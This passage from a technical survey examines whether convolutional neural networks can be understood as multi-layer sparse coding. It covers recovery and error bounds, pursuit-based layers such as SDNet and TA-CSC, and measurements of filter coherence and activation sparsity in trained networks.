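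In the example, the bound on the first-layer error is √2 × 1.6 ≈ 2.26, which is also the actual error. The guarantee then requires a second-layer coefficient above 4.53, but the coefficient is only 3.61. The forward pass still finds the support, because the theorem covers the worst error of that size and the actual error does not activate any wrong shift of c.

Part of the bound's growth comes from the proof. If a dictionary is orthogonal and hard thresholding finds the right support, the total energy of the error cannot increase, yet the bound still grows by √pᵢ. Papyan and colleagues suspect that a proof that doesn't go through individual coefficients would give a smaller bound. But the shrinkage from soft thresholding is a real error that carries into later layers.

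Even with a better algorithm, the theoretical error bound would still grow with depth. Papyan and colleagues also bound the error of any solution to the noisy deep coding problem, which allows a mismatch at every layer, and this bound at least doubles with each layer. They suggest that random noise might accumulate less than the worst-case noise they assume.

### Sparse filters and strides

ML-CSC requires z₁ = D₂z₂ to be sparse, but a sparse z₂ does not usually make D₂z₂ sparse. A second-layer filter of 3 × 3 positions and 64 channels has 576 weights. If all are non-zero, a single active coefficient in z₂ creates 576 non-zeros in one small region of z₁.

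Sulam and colleagues point out that with random Gaussian filters the model is empty, since every entry of D₂z₂ is non-zero with probability one. Their further claim that even a dense z₂ could not produce a sparse z₁ is too strong, because a dense z₂ can generally produce any z₁ if D₂ has more columns than rows. But a combination of k random atoms with freely chosen coefficients can generally make only k − 1 entries zero, so the conclusion that the model is empty holds when both codes must be sparse.

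One remedy is to make the filters sparse. If each filter of Dᵢ has at most s non-zero weights, a patch of zᵢ₋₁ has at most s·kᵢ non-zeros. The number of non-zeros allowed in the deepest code and the number of non-zero weights per filter therefore limit the non-zeros in every earlier code. The other remedy is stride, which removes coefficients at regular positions.

### Tests on synthetic signals

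Papyan and colleagues used both remedies to generate signals that obey the model. Each layer had a single filter with a stride of 6. The first layer's filter was the wavelet of length 29 from their stride experiment. The later layers shared one filter of length 20, with seven non-zero weights and a coherence of 0.0043. Because these weights were whole numbers between −8 and 8 before scaling, overlapping copies of the filter could cancel exactly but could not leave a tiny remainder, which would have worsened the ratio of the smallest to the largest coefficient.

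For three layers, they drew a 100-entry z₃, set between 20 and 66 of its entries to +1 or −1, and multiplied it by the dictionaries in turn. This gave a z₂ of 600 entries, a z₁ of 3,600 and a signal of 21,600 samples. All the signals satisfied the theorem's conditions, and both hard and soft thresholding recovered every support.

The error grew with depth, although for hard thresholding it was about the same in the second and third layers. Soft thresholding was less accurate than hard thresholding in every layer. It improved when Papyan and colleagues used the lowest threshold that kept the true number of non-zeros, but remained worse. They suggest that learned biases might similarly reduce the loss of accuracy in real networks.

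These signals are an easy test. Each stripe of z₂ and z₃ has only seven coefficients, of which up to six were non-zero in z₂ and up to seven in z₃. The first dictionary has only one atom for every six samples, and its atoms barely overlap, so the responses nearly equal the code. The problem is much harder for a network with dozens of filters at every position.

Even here, thresholding failed to find the correct supports with five layers, although the noise was less than a millionth of the signal's amplitude. Running basis pursuit in each layer still found them. The five-layer signals, of 777,600 samples each, did not meet the theorem's conditions. Each multiplication by a dictionary spreads the coefficients over a wider range, so the ratio of the largest coefficient to the smallest is worst in z₁. For this z₁, the theorem allows a ratio of at most about 270, even without noise. Papyan and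 colleagues believe that batch normalisation, which rescales responses inside a network, is connected to this problem, but they do not analyse it.

### Solving for the deepest code first

Sulam and colleagues avoid accumulating errors by projecting the noisy signal onto the whole model. Their algorithm estimates the deepest code directly, using the product D₁D₂…D_L as one dictionary. It then computes the other codes by multiplication, ẑᵢ₋₁ = Dᵢẑᵢ, so the estimates agree with one another. In the length-6 example, this method returns √13 and then the exact values 3 and 2.

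If the noise has total length E, the exact solution of the projection problem satisfies

‖zᵢ − ẑᵢ‖² ≤ 4E²/(1 − (2kᵢ − 1)μ⁽ⁱ⁾),

where μ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the coherence of the product D₁…Dᵢ and kᵢ must be below ½(1 + 1/μ⁽ⁱ⁾). The bound contains no product over layers. When basis pursuit estimates the deepest code, the bound is smallest there and grows towards the signal, by a factor of about √3 per layer if consecutive filters have similar sizes. This result assumes that overlapping atoms never cancel, which the whole-number filters of the synthetic experiments do not guarantee.

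They also learned the dictionaries from MNIST, penalising non-zero weights in every layer after the first. In a three-layer model, D₂ became 99% sparse, leaving an average of about 8 non-zero weights out of 800 in each second-layer filter, and D₃ became 99.8% sparse. The first-layer filters resembled small edges and blobs, and the third-layer molecules resembled digits or parts of digits. The coherence of the products often fell with depth, because large digit-like shapes overlap less than small edges do.

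To compare the two approaches, Sulam and colleagues projected 500 test digits onto the learned model, added noise and tried to recover the codes. The layer-by-layer method found only a small fraction of the correct supports, even though it used a stronger pursuit than thresholding and was given the true number of non-zeros. Its first-layer codes fitted the noisy image better but could not be built from D₂. The projection method made almost no mistakes, but the test favours this method because every digit had first been altered to fit the model exactly.

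The projection method suits the model better than the forward pass does, but it no longer describes the forward pass of an ordinary network. Sulam and colleagues note that replacing their pursuit of the deepest code with one thresholding step gives a convolutional network whose only ReLU comes after the last layer, so all the earlier layers are linear.

*Multi-Layer Sparse Coding* (2018) explains why the middle codes are still useful to a pursuit. Only the deepest code is a synthesis code, whose coefficients build the signal. The middle layers provide an analysis description, in which each zero in z₁ = D₂z₂ means that a row of D₂ is orthogonal to z₂, which narrows the choice of z₂. The paper's Holistic Pursuit uses both kinds of information by alternating synthesis and analysis steps.

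### Average-case bounds

The worst-case bounds are pessimistic because they allow for interference as large as kμz_max. In *Towards an understanding of CNNs*, Murray and Tanner (2018) instead consider coefficients with random signs. The contributions then partly cancel, and the total is typically at most about √k μz_max. As a result, the number of non-zeros that thresholding can handle scales with 1/μ² instead of 1/μ.

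Their model gives every atom a random sign in every layer, which is equivalent to giving every coefficient a random sign. Murray and Tanner explain in a poster, *Deep CNN Sparse Coding Analysis*, that they replace ReLU with hard thresholding because the analysis depends on these signs. For one layer without noise, thresholding finds the support with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≤ (z_min/z_max)² / (8μ² ln(2Nm/δ)),

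where N is the number of positions and m the number of filters. The estimate keeps the largest responses, and the method must know how many to keep.

The average-case bound's better scaling helps only when the coherence is very low. In the earlier example, two filters of length 64 have a coherence of 0.063. For a signal of 10,000 samples with equal coefficients and a 1% chance of failure, the average-case bound allows two non-zeros per stripe, while the worst-case bound allows eight. The average-case bound allows more only when the coherence is below about 0.016. It also depends on the square of the coefficient ratio, so unequal coefficients reduce it faster than they reduce the worst-case bound.

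The extension to several layers has a gap because the proof treats the error inherited from the previous layer as independent of the current layer's signs. The previous layer's code depends on those signs, so its error does too. Treating the inherited error ε as worst-case closes the gap, but replaces z_min with z_min − 2ε in the formula above. Murray and Tanner's bound on the size of the error is still the worst-case recursion for hard thresholding, so it grows with depth.

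### What pooling does to the chain

All of these results leave out pooling. With max pooling, the second layer receives a shortened map, h₁ = pool(z₁), and its dictionary has to build h₁ instead of z₁. The equation z₁ = D₂z₂ no longer holds because its two sides have different lengths.

The switches repair the equation. If z₁ has at most one non-zero per pool, let U be the matrix that performs unpooling with the switches. Then z₁ = Uh₁, and

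x = D₁UD₂z₂.

The deconvolutional networks of Zeiler and colleagues use switches in this way. But U depends on the input, so the dictionary of molecules is no longer fixed. Without the switches, z₂ determines h₁ but not z₁ or x. In the length-6 example with one pool per filter, 36 different codes z₁ share the pooled values 3 and 2. These values don't record that b lies three positions after a, which filter c encoded.

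For the same reason, the projection method of Sulam and colleagues does not carry over directly, because it computes the earlier codes from the deepest one by multiplication. They list pooling as an open question. Pooling may matter in practice, since they report a 1.15% error rate for classifying MNIST digits from their codes and 0.48% for an autoencoder with pooling. But that autoencoder used 51,200 features per image, more than ten times as many as their model.

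Pooling also makes it easier to keep the model's intermediate representations sparse. Unpooling inserts zeros between the pooled values, so Uh₁ can be sparse even if h₁ is dense, and the filters of D₂ need fewer zeros. Stride had a similar effect in the synthetic experiments, but it put the zeros at fixed positions. The extra zeros are not enough for the coherence guarantees. With 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels on a greyscale image and pools of 2 × 2, a stripe can still have 576 non-zeros. The coherence of such filters is at least 0.31, so the guarantees allow at most two non-zeros per stripe.

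### Stability with pooling between layers

Czaja, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Maximal function pooling with applications*, study a deep coding problem in which each dictionary builds the pooled map of the layer before:

x = D₁z₁, h₁ = pool(z₁), h₁ = D₂z₂, h₂ = pool(z₂), and so on.

They credit this formulation to Kabkab (2017), who proved that its solutions are stable under noise for max and average pooling. Czaja and colleagues prove the same for maximal function pooling, or maxfun. In each pool, maxfun averages the responses over centred squares of increasing size, starting at 3 × 3, and returns the largest average. Its output therefore lies between those of average and max pooling.

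The sparsity conditions and the error bound are the same as without pooling. The proof needs only one new fact, that pooling never increases the distance between two codes. This holds for max pooling with disjoint pools because a maximum changes by no more than the largest change among its entries. The error in h₁ is therefore no larger than the error in z₁, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

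This is a weak property. A pooling function that always returned zero would also satisfy it, so the theorem does not measure how much information pooling keeps. The theorem also does not show how to recover z₁ from h₁, and it concerns solutions of the deep coding problem, which the forward pass only approximates.

The same fact extends Theorem 10 to a forward pass with max pooling if the codes are non-negative. Once thresholding has found the right support, the error in each pooled value is at most the largest error in a single coefficient, and empty pools stay empty. The recursion for εᵢ then holds with pᵢ as the number of non-zeros in a patch of the pooled map. The guarantee covers the pooled values that the next layer receives, but the positions that pooling discarded remain unknown.

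## Networks that run several sparse-coding steps per layer

An ordinary convolutional layer performs only the first step of a pursuit, so each response still includes interference from neighbouring atoms. Further steps can remove that interference. Several groups have designed layers that perform these steps, and some have trained image classifiers with such layers, which gives an idea of how much the extra steps matter.

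### What the second step adds

For non-negative codes, a pursuit with step size 1/c repeats

zᵗ = ReLU(zᵗ⁻¹ + (1/c)(Dᵀ(x − Dzᵗ⁻¹) − β)),

where zᵗ is the code after t steps. If the code starts at zero, there is nothing to subtract from x, and the first step gives

z¹ = (1/c) ReLU(Dᵀx − β).

With c = 1 this is the ordinary layer, and any other c only rescales its output.

From the second step on, the filters respond to the residual x − Dzᵗ⁻¹ instead of the signal itself. Multiplying out the brackets shows what this does to the coefficients:

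zᵗ = ReLU((1/c)(Dᵀx − β) + (I − DᵀD/c)zᵗ⁻¹).

For two different atoms dᵢ and dⱼ, the matrix I − DᵀD/c has the entry −dᵢᵀdⱼ/c, so each active atom lowers the values of similar atoms in proportion to its coefficient and their overlap. Gregor and LeCun (2010) call this mutual inhibition in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. Their example is an image edge and two filters with nearly the same orientation. A single-step layer activates both, even if one alone would reconstruct the edge well, but with inhibition the better match can suppress the other.

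The signal 3a₁ + b₄ in the length-6 dictionary, whose support no single threshold can find, shows the effect. With c = 2 and β = 0.2, the repeated steps give:

| Step | a₁ | b₄ | b₂ | a₂ | a₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 17 | 2.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

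After the first step, the response of b₂ to the residual is only 0.23, because the code already accounts for most of what b₂ was responding to. The response of b₄ is still 0.53. By the third step b₄ has a larger coefficient than b₂, and from step 17 only the two true atoms are active. Their coefficients settle at 2.8 and 0.8, each too small by β.

Competition can deactivate some atoms and keep others only if the atoms differ in some way. If all six samples equal 1, the six shifts of filter a respond equally and every later step updates them equally, so they all stay active no matter how many steps the network runs. The ℓ1 penalty does not favor using fewer of them, since six coefficients of 1/√2 have the same sum as three of √2. Max pooling over pairs could break this tie.

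### Unrolling the steps

Writing out T steps of the loop gives a network with T layers. The layers all use the same filters, so the extra steps add no parameters. Each step also uses the original signal x, which a skip connection carries past the earlier steps. A second skip connection carries the previous code forward, so each step only adds a correction to it.

Residual networks, a widely used type of image classifier, also add corrections to a running representation. Papyan and colleagues call the resemblance close but not exact. Residual networks learn new filters for every block, and their blocks do not receive the original input again. The first sparse-coding step in a layer needs one convolution and each later step needs two, so T steps take 2T − 1 convolutions.

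In the locally competitive algorithm, the inhibition is an explicit connection between units. Each coefficient zⱼ has an internal state uⱼ, and the updates are

u ← (1 − τ)u + τ(Dᵀx − (DᵀD − I)z), z = S_β(u),

where τ sets the speed. With τ = 1, this is the same loop as iterative soft thresholding (ISTA) with c = 1. Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke (2026) built a convolutional version for Intel's Loihi 2, a chip designed to imitate networks of neurons, and describe it in *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*. They computed the inhibitory connections from the overlaps between filters and ran 1,000 iterations per image.

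In the configurations for which Kasenbacher and colleagues list absolute figures, a workstation graphics processor was about 2 to 55 times faster than the Loihi 2 chip, but Loihi 2 used 4 to 89 times less energy. The chip's reconstructions were often less accurate, which they attribute partly to its limited numerical precision. They tested only image reconstruction, not classification.

### Layered basis pursuit

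Papyan and colleagues propose running the steps to convergence in each layer before starting the next. This layered basis pursuit solves

minimise ½‖ẑᵢ₋₁ − Dᵢzᵢ‖² + βᵢ‖zᵢ‖₁

for each layer i, with the signal as ẑ₀. Without noise, it minimises ‖zᵢ‖₁ subject to Dᵢzᵢ = ẑᵢ₋₁ instead.

Their Theorem 11 covers noiseless signals that follow the ML-CSC model. If the densest stripe in every layer has

kᵢ < ½(1 + 1/μᵢ)

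non-zeros, layered basis pursuit recovers all the codes exactly. This is the same condition that makes the codes unique, and the proof works through the layers in the same way.

In the two-layer version of the length-6 example, the method returns 3 and 2 in the first layer and √13 ≈ 3.61 in the second, where the forward pass returned at most 1.39. The condition does not involve the ratio of the smallest to the largest coefficient, so large coefficients no longer prevent the method from recovering small ones.

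Theorem 12 allows for noise of length at most ε₀ in any patch. It requires

kᵢ < ⅓(1 + 1/μᵢ)

and sets βᵢ to four times the error bound of the previous layer. The estimated support then contains no false atoms, though it may miss small coefficients. With at most pⱼ non-zeros per patch in layer j, the error in any patch of layer i is at most

εᵢ = ε₀ · 7.5ⁱ · √(p₁p₂…pᵢ).

With five layers and six non-zeros per patch, the error bound for layered basis pursuit multiplies the noise by (7.5√6)⁵, or about 2.1 million. The bound for the ordinary forward pass grows by a factor of at least 2√6 per layer, or about 2,800 over five layers, but it also includes errors from interference and shrinkage that remain when there is no noise. The bound for layered basis pursuit falls to zero as the noise does.

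Papyan and colleagues expect the condition of Theorem 12 to be easier to meet than the one for thresholding. Without noise, this is true only if the smallest coefficient is less than about two thirds of the largest. The length-6 dictionary has μ = ½, so Theorem 12 requires k < 1, and even one non-zero per stripe narrowly fails the condition.

The results of the synthetic tests also depended on the circumstances. On noiseless three-layer signals, layered basis pursuit made no errors. Papyan and colleagues then tested two-layer signals with moderate coefficient ratios and noise about 2,700 times weaker than the signal. All the methods found the correct supports. With the theorem's values of βᵢ, layered basis pursuit was about as accurate as soft thresholding and less accurate than hard thresholding. When they chose βᵢ by hand, it was clearly more accurate than both in the second layer.

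### Solving for all layers together

When there is noise, the codes from layered basis pursuit are inconsistent with one another, like those from the forward pass. Sulam, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) address this in *On Multi-Layer Basis Pursuit, Efficient Algorithms and Convolutional Neural Networks* by treating the deepest code as the only unknown. For two layers, they

minimise ½‖x − D₁D₂z₂‖² + β₁‖D₂z₂‖₁ + β₂‖z₂‖₁.

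The middle term keeps the first-layer code sparse. It also makes an ordinary ISTA step hard to compute, because D₂ mixes the coefficients inside the ℓ1 norm. Their approximation, multi-layer ISTA, first calculates z₁ = D₂z₂. With step sizes of one, it then computes

u = S_β₁(z₁ + D₁ᵀ(x − D₁z₁))

z₂ ← S_β₂(z₂ + D₂ᵀ(u − z₁)).

When the iteration starts from zero, the first pass computes S_β₂(D₂ᵀS_β₁(D₁ᵀx)), which is the forward pass of a two-layer network with a two-sided threshold. Every later pass runs through the whole network again, so the deeper code can correct the first layer's estimate. Layered basis pursuit, by contrast, finishes the first layer before starting the second.

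Sulam and colleagues proved that once the iterates have nearly stopped changing, the objective can be arbitrarily close to its minimum. They also trained such networks to classify images, and these consistently outperformed the corresponding feedforward networks with the same number of parameters.

### Learning to need fewer steps

Gregor and LeCun wanted sparse codes quickly enough for real-time recognition. Even FISTA, a version of ISTA that speeds up convergence with a momentum term, can need several dozen iterations. Their learned ISTA, or LISTA, keeps the form of the loop,

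z ← S_θ(Wx + Vz),

but runs it for a small fixed number of steps. ISTA would calculate W = Dᵀ/c and V = I − DᵀD/c from the dictionary. LISTA learns W, V and the thresholds θ from examples. For each training input, a conventional algorithm first finds the optimal code, and training then reduces the squared difference between that code and the network's output.

The trained network can outperform ISTA because it only has to work on inputs like those in its training set. Moreau and Bruna (2016) point out that ISTA and FISTA are optimal among first-order methods for their general class of problems but don't use the distribution of the data. Gregor and LeCun also trained a version of coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time. The trained version reached the same error as the original algorithm with a tenth of the computation. Gregor and LeCun give no guarantee that either network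 approaches the true code if it runs for more steps than it was trained for.

In a separate test, Gregor and LeCun let a single-step network learn the shape of its non-linearity. The learned function was almost exactly a soft threshold, with slightly rounded corners. This supports thresholding as a good way to predict sparse codes, but the result may not carry over to networks trained on image labels, which have a different objective.

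*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) describes later versions that give each step its own matrices and threshold, which makes them more like an ordinary deep network. Chou and colleagues present a bound on how much worse a related network can do on new data than on training data. This network learns only an orthonormal basis, which all its steps share, and the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

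Learning W and V separately also weakens the connection to sparse coding, because the two matrices no longer have to come from a single dictionary. Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* and keep the dictionary in their own network.

### Sparse coding layers in image classifiers

Dai and colleagues built SDNet by replacing the first convolution of a residual network with a pursuit and leaving the rest unchanged. The new layer runs two iterations of FISTA with β = 0.1. The momentum term is still zero in the second iteration, so these are the same as two steps of ISTA, one more than an ordinary layer takes. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce classification errors and rescales every atom to length one after each update.

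SDNet-18 was about as accurate as ResNet-18, the 18-layer residual network it was based on. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 95.20%, compared with 95.54% for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, its accuracy was 78.31%, compared with 77.82%. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes, it was 69.47%, compared with 68.98%.

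Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) made β learnable in *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*. Their network, TA-CSC, also takes two steps per layer but learns a separate β for each layer, together with the filters. A small additional penalty on the size of the codes encourages sparsity. The ImageNet results of both groups are:

| Network | Convolutions replaced | β | Accuracy | Training images per second |
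|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | – | 68.98% | 2,100 |
| SDNet-18 | first | fixed | 69.47% | 1,800 |
| SDNet-18 | all | fixed | 69.37% | 490 |
| TA-CSC-18 | first | learned | 71.12% | 1,689 |
| TA-CSC-18 | all | learned | 72.53% | 153 |
| ResNet-34 | none | – | 72.83% | 1,400 |

SDNet-18 and TA-CSC-18 both take two steps, so the gain from 68.98% to 72.53% does not measure the value of a second step. Replacing all of SDNet-18's convolutions instead of one made no real difference. With only the first convolution replaced, the two networks have the same architecture, yet TA-CSC-18 is 1.65 points better. That difference must come from the learned β, the additional penalty or other details of training.

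The baselines add to the uncertainty. Qin and colleagues say they used the same training protocol for all networks, but their figures for ResNet-18 and SDNet-18, including memory use and speed, are identical to those of Dai and colleagues. This suggests that Qin and colleagues copied the results instead of retraining the two networks. Neither group reports how much accuracy varies between training runs.

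Simpler uses of extra computation can also improve accuracy. ResNet-34, an ordinary network with about twice as many layers and parameters as the full TA-CSC-18, is slightly more accurate and trains nine times as fast. Both groups tested only residual networks of modest size, so it is unclear whether larger or more modern classifiers would benefit from extra sparse-coding steps.

### Noisy images

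The theory predicts that sparse coding layers should cope well with noise if β grows with the noise level. Both groups tested this on standard sets of corrupted images after training on clean ones. For Gaussian noise, averaged over five levels of severity, the accuracies were:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, β adjusted | ImageNet | ImageNet, β adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.43% | – | 22.73% | – |
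| SDNet-18, first layer | 50.58% | 64.92% | 24.98% | 29.16% |
| TA-CSC-18, first layer | 51.62% | 66.79% | 25.63% | 29.95% |
| TA-CSC-18, all layers | 53.98% | 68.34% | 27.22% | 30.96% |

To adjust β, Dai and colleagues added noise of the same type to the training images and found the best β for each noise level. They fitted a line that predicts β from the size of the residual, which they could also measure on the test images. The chosen β rose from 0.49 for the weakest Gaussian noise to 0.94 for the strongest, as the theory predicts. The method requires knowing the type of noise in advance. Qin and colleagues instead adjusted β using 100 unlabeled corrupted images.

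Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from adjusting β, and ResNet-18 received no comparable help. One option for ResNet-18 could be to update the averages and variances that batch normalisation uses. Qin and colleagues report 64.91% for SDNet-18 with this update alone, which would make it about as effective as adjusting β. However, their results in all seven noise tests are within 0.04 points of those Dai and colleagues had reported for SDNet-18 with an adjusted β. It is surprising for two different methods to agree so closely, so the comparison needs checking. There is no such result for ResNet-18, and Qin and colleagues' own method may also update these statistics.

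The results for adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to cause a wrong answer, are less convincing. With β = 0.1, SDNet-18 was almost as vulnerable as ResNet-18, classifying 0.11% of the images correctly under the stronger attack, compared with 0.01% for ResNet-18. Changing β raised SDNet-18's accuracy to 35.18%, but Dai and colleagues had designed the attack for β = 0.1, and an attacker who knew the new value could design one for it.

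### What the extra steps say about ordinary layers

The most direct evidence on the number of steps comes from experiments that change only this number. With only the first layer replaced, going from two steps to eight raised TA-CSC-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.18% to 96.93%. The same change raised SDNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.47% to 69.79%. The gains were larger with noise. Accuracy rose from 29.16% to 30.91% for Gaussian noise and from 22.01% to 25.69% for impulse noise, which corrupts isolated pixels. Eight steps need 15 convolutions in the first layer, while two steps need three. Neither group reports a one-step version, which would be the closest comparison with an ordinary layer.

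Two steps are probably too few for an accurate sparse code. Dai and colleagues found that 52% of the coefficients in SDNet-18's sparse coding layer were zero on CIFAR-10. With 64 filters, this leaves about 31 non-zero coefficients per pixel. The ℓ1 problem always has a solution with no more non-zero coefficients than the signal has values, which for three colour channels means at most three per pixel on average. The layer evidently stops long before reaching such a solution, but the network still classifies as well as ResNet-18.

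An ordinary network may therefore lose little by taking only one step. The code from that step may be accurate enough for the task, or the later layers may learn to work with an inaccurate one. Classification accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it does not measure whether any layer recovered the right atoms.

SDNet also shows that filters can serve as a dictionary and still support good classification. When Dai and colleagues replaced every convolution, they could rebuild images from deeper layers by multiplying the codes by each dictionary in turn. Early layers preserved fine detail, while deeper ones preserved only blurred outlines. But SDNet also uses its filters to rebuild each layer's input during training, because the second step subtracts the reconstruction Dz from the input x. An ordinary layer doesn't do this subtraction, so the result may not apply to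 its filters.

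## How closely trained networks fit the assumptions

The recovery guarantees assume atoms that overlap little and codes with few non-zero entries. The analysis of max pooling also assumes a dictionary that nearly preserves the length of every allowed code. In 2017, Gilbert and colleagues measured all three properties on VGGNet, an image classifier from 2014 with 13 convolutional layers. Other researchers have since studied overlap and sparsity in newer networks, though usually with different measures.

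### Overlap between trained filters

The table shows six VGGNet layers. For example, conv(5,2) is the second convolution in the fifth block. All filters cover 3 × 3 positions, so a stripe covers 5 × 5 positions in every feature map. The last column is the size of a stripe multiplied by the share of non-zero activations.

| Layer | Coherence, trained filters | Coherence, random filters | Non-zero activations | Average non-zeros per stripe |
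|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv(1,1) | 0.943 | 0.670 | 49.1% | 786 |
| conv(1,2) | 0.734 | 0.122 | 69.7% | 1,115 |
| conv(2,2) | 0.747 | 0.105 | 49.7% | 1,590 |
| conv(3,3) | 0.519 | 0.080 | 28.7% | 1,837 |
| conv(5,2) | 0.410 | 0.067 | 20.6% | 2,637 |
| conv(5,3) | 0.405 | 0.067 | 7.3% | 934 |

The first layer is a special case because its filters have only 27 weights each, so even random ones overlap strongly. In AlexNet, the coherence of the trained filters falls from 0.92 in the first layer to 0.34 in the fifth, while that of random filters stays between 0.09 and 0.20.

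Coherence measures only the largest overlap, so a single pair of near-duplicate filters is enough to make it high. Later work suggests that the overlap is more widespread. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained a VGG network with larger filters and found that the filters' spatial patterns were smooth and redundant, with a few basic patterns accounting for most of the variation. This smoothness raises the coherence. Much the same patterns appeared in networks trained on other image sets, and even in one trained on random labels.

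Filters also overlap in how they combine channels. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) describes a network with 128 channels whose weights could be projected onto about 30 directions without loss of accuracy. Any 128 unit vectors in a 30-dimensional space include a pair whose inner product is at least 0.16 in absolute value, so some coherence follows from this compression alone.

Studies differ on whether filters become more similar with depth. Coherence falls with depth in VGGNet and AlexNet, but *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that filters become more similar with depth in a residual network. Gavrikov and Keuper's *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) describes last-layer filters that collapse into a few repeated patterns. Part of the difference may arise because Gavrikov and Keuper compare single-channel 3 × 3 slices of filters, whereas coherence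 measures the overlap between whole filters, which have 4,608 weights in the last block of VGGNet. Two filters can reuse the same slices in different combinations and still overlap little.

Smooth filters remain common in current networks. ConvNeXt V2, for example, uses 7 × 7 filters that each cover a single channel. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, model eight patterns that represent these filters, including a Gaussian blob and several derivatives of Gaussians. A reduced network that used only eight idealised filters was almost as accurate as one with freely trained filters. A Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of one pixel has an inner product of 0.78 with a copy of itself one pixel away. After filtering, ConvNeXt mixes the channels before applying its non-linearity. A mixed filter's overlap with a shifted copy of itself is a weighted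 average of the overlaps in the separate channels, so sharper filters in some channels can lower it.

### Too many non-zeros

For a coherence of 0.41, the limit (1 + 1/μ)/2 is 1.72, so the guarantees for conv(5,2) apply only if no stripe has more than one non-zero coefficient. Each stripe in this layer has 5 × 5 × 512 = 12,800 coefficients, of which about 2,600 are non-zero on average, so the densest stripe has at least that many. Random filters would raise the limit only to seven. A limit above 2,600 would require a coherence below 0.0002.

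The worst-case theorems also allow only one non-zero per stripe in the other five layers in the table, so they do not cover VGGNet. Murray and Tanner's average-case bound does not cover it either, because at a coherence of 0.41 it allows less than one non-zero even if all coefficients are equal.

The limit applies to the true code, not to the measured activations, which may include many false responses caused by interference. But when the thresholding theorem's condition holds, the two have the same support. If the true code is as dense as the activations, it violates that condition, and if it is much sparser, the layer has not recovered its support. The guarantee does not describe the layer in either case.

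A code does not always have to be sparse to be unique, however. Layer conv(5,2) has 512 input channels and 512 filters, so its dictionary has as many atoms as the input has numbers. If those atoms are linearly independent, every input has exactly one code, but that code may not be sparse, and one thresholding step may not come close to it.

The measurements also show that the network violates one-per-pool sparsity, the assumption that each pool contains at most one non-zero activation. In conv(5,3), 7.3% of activations are non-zero. If the assumption held, 2 × 2 max pooling would raise this share fourfold, to 29.2%. It rises only to 13.1%, so pools with any non-zero activations contain 2.2 of them on average. Across all five pooling layers, this average ranges from 2.2 to 3.5. Max pooling in this network therefore discards many positive responses, all of which have to count as interference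 under the theory.

Newer networks are no sparser. *Sparse Convolutional Recurrent Learning for Efficient Event-based Neuromorphic Object Detection* (2025) reports that 20% to 50% of the values in standard residual blocks are zero. In *Bug or Feature²* (2026), Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues found that 43.6% of the values entering ReLU were negative in a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, so about 56% of the activations were non-zero.

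Shvetsov and colleagues also forced several kinds of networks to be sparser. Performance stayed nearly flat until about 70% of the activations were zero and then dropped sharply, though the point of the drop depended on the architecture. One non-zero in a stripe of 12,800 coefficients would mean 99.99% zeros. The kinds of networks they tested would probably not work at the sparsity the guarantees require.

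### Where the zeros come from

Zeros in the activations are weak evidence that images have sparse codes, because training can produce zeros for other reasons. Shvetsov and colleagues prove that, early in training, ReLU and the usual loss functions tend to push the weights of later layers downwards. More responses then fall below zero, and ReLU sets them to zero. The same drift appeared when they trained a small network on random inputs with random targets, which have no structure to encode.

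Batch normalisation, which most residual networks apply before ReLU, largely removes this drift by centring the responses. It subtracts the average response v̄ of each filter, divides by the standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned factor g and adds a learned number h. For positive g,

ReLU(g(v − v̄)/s + h) = (g/s) · ReLU(v − (v̄ − hs/g)).

A trained network uses fixed values of v̄ and s, so this is still thresholding, with a threshold of v̄ − hs/g. If h is small, the threshold is near the average response, and roughly half of the responses pass. A sparse coding threshold would have to exceed the interference from other atoms, so it would usually be much higher.

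In *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025) compared networks with and without batch normalisation. Normalisation made a 13-layer VGG network sparser and a small network for handwritten digits less sparse, but both classified new images better with it. Potgieter and colleagues conclude that sparsity does not correlate with how well a network generalises.

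*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that units' contributions to the output of ResNet-50 are more consistently sparse than their activations. This is a different kind of sparsity from sparse activations, because a unit's contribution depends on the later layers as well as on the input.

### Typical codes and worst-case codes

To address the problem of high coherence, Gilbert and colleagues measured ‖Dz‖/‖z‖ directly. The model-RIP requires this ratio to be close to 1. They first drew 1,000 random codes for conv(5,2), with at most one non-zero per 2 × 2 pool and values spread evenly between −1 and 1. The ratios clustered around 1, with a slightly wider spread than for random filters.

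The centre of this cluster says little about the filters. For atoms of length one,

‖Dz‖² = ‖z‖² + Σ over i ≠ j of zᵢzⱼ dᵢᵀdⱼ.

When the coefficients have random signs, the terms in the sum average to zero, whatever the inner products are. The squared ratio therefore averages 1 for every dictionary with unit-length atoms, even one whose atoms are all identical. Only the spread of the squared ratio depends on how much the atoms overlap, and it reflects the typical overlap, not the largest one.

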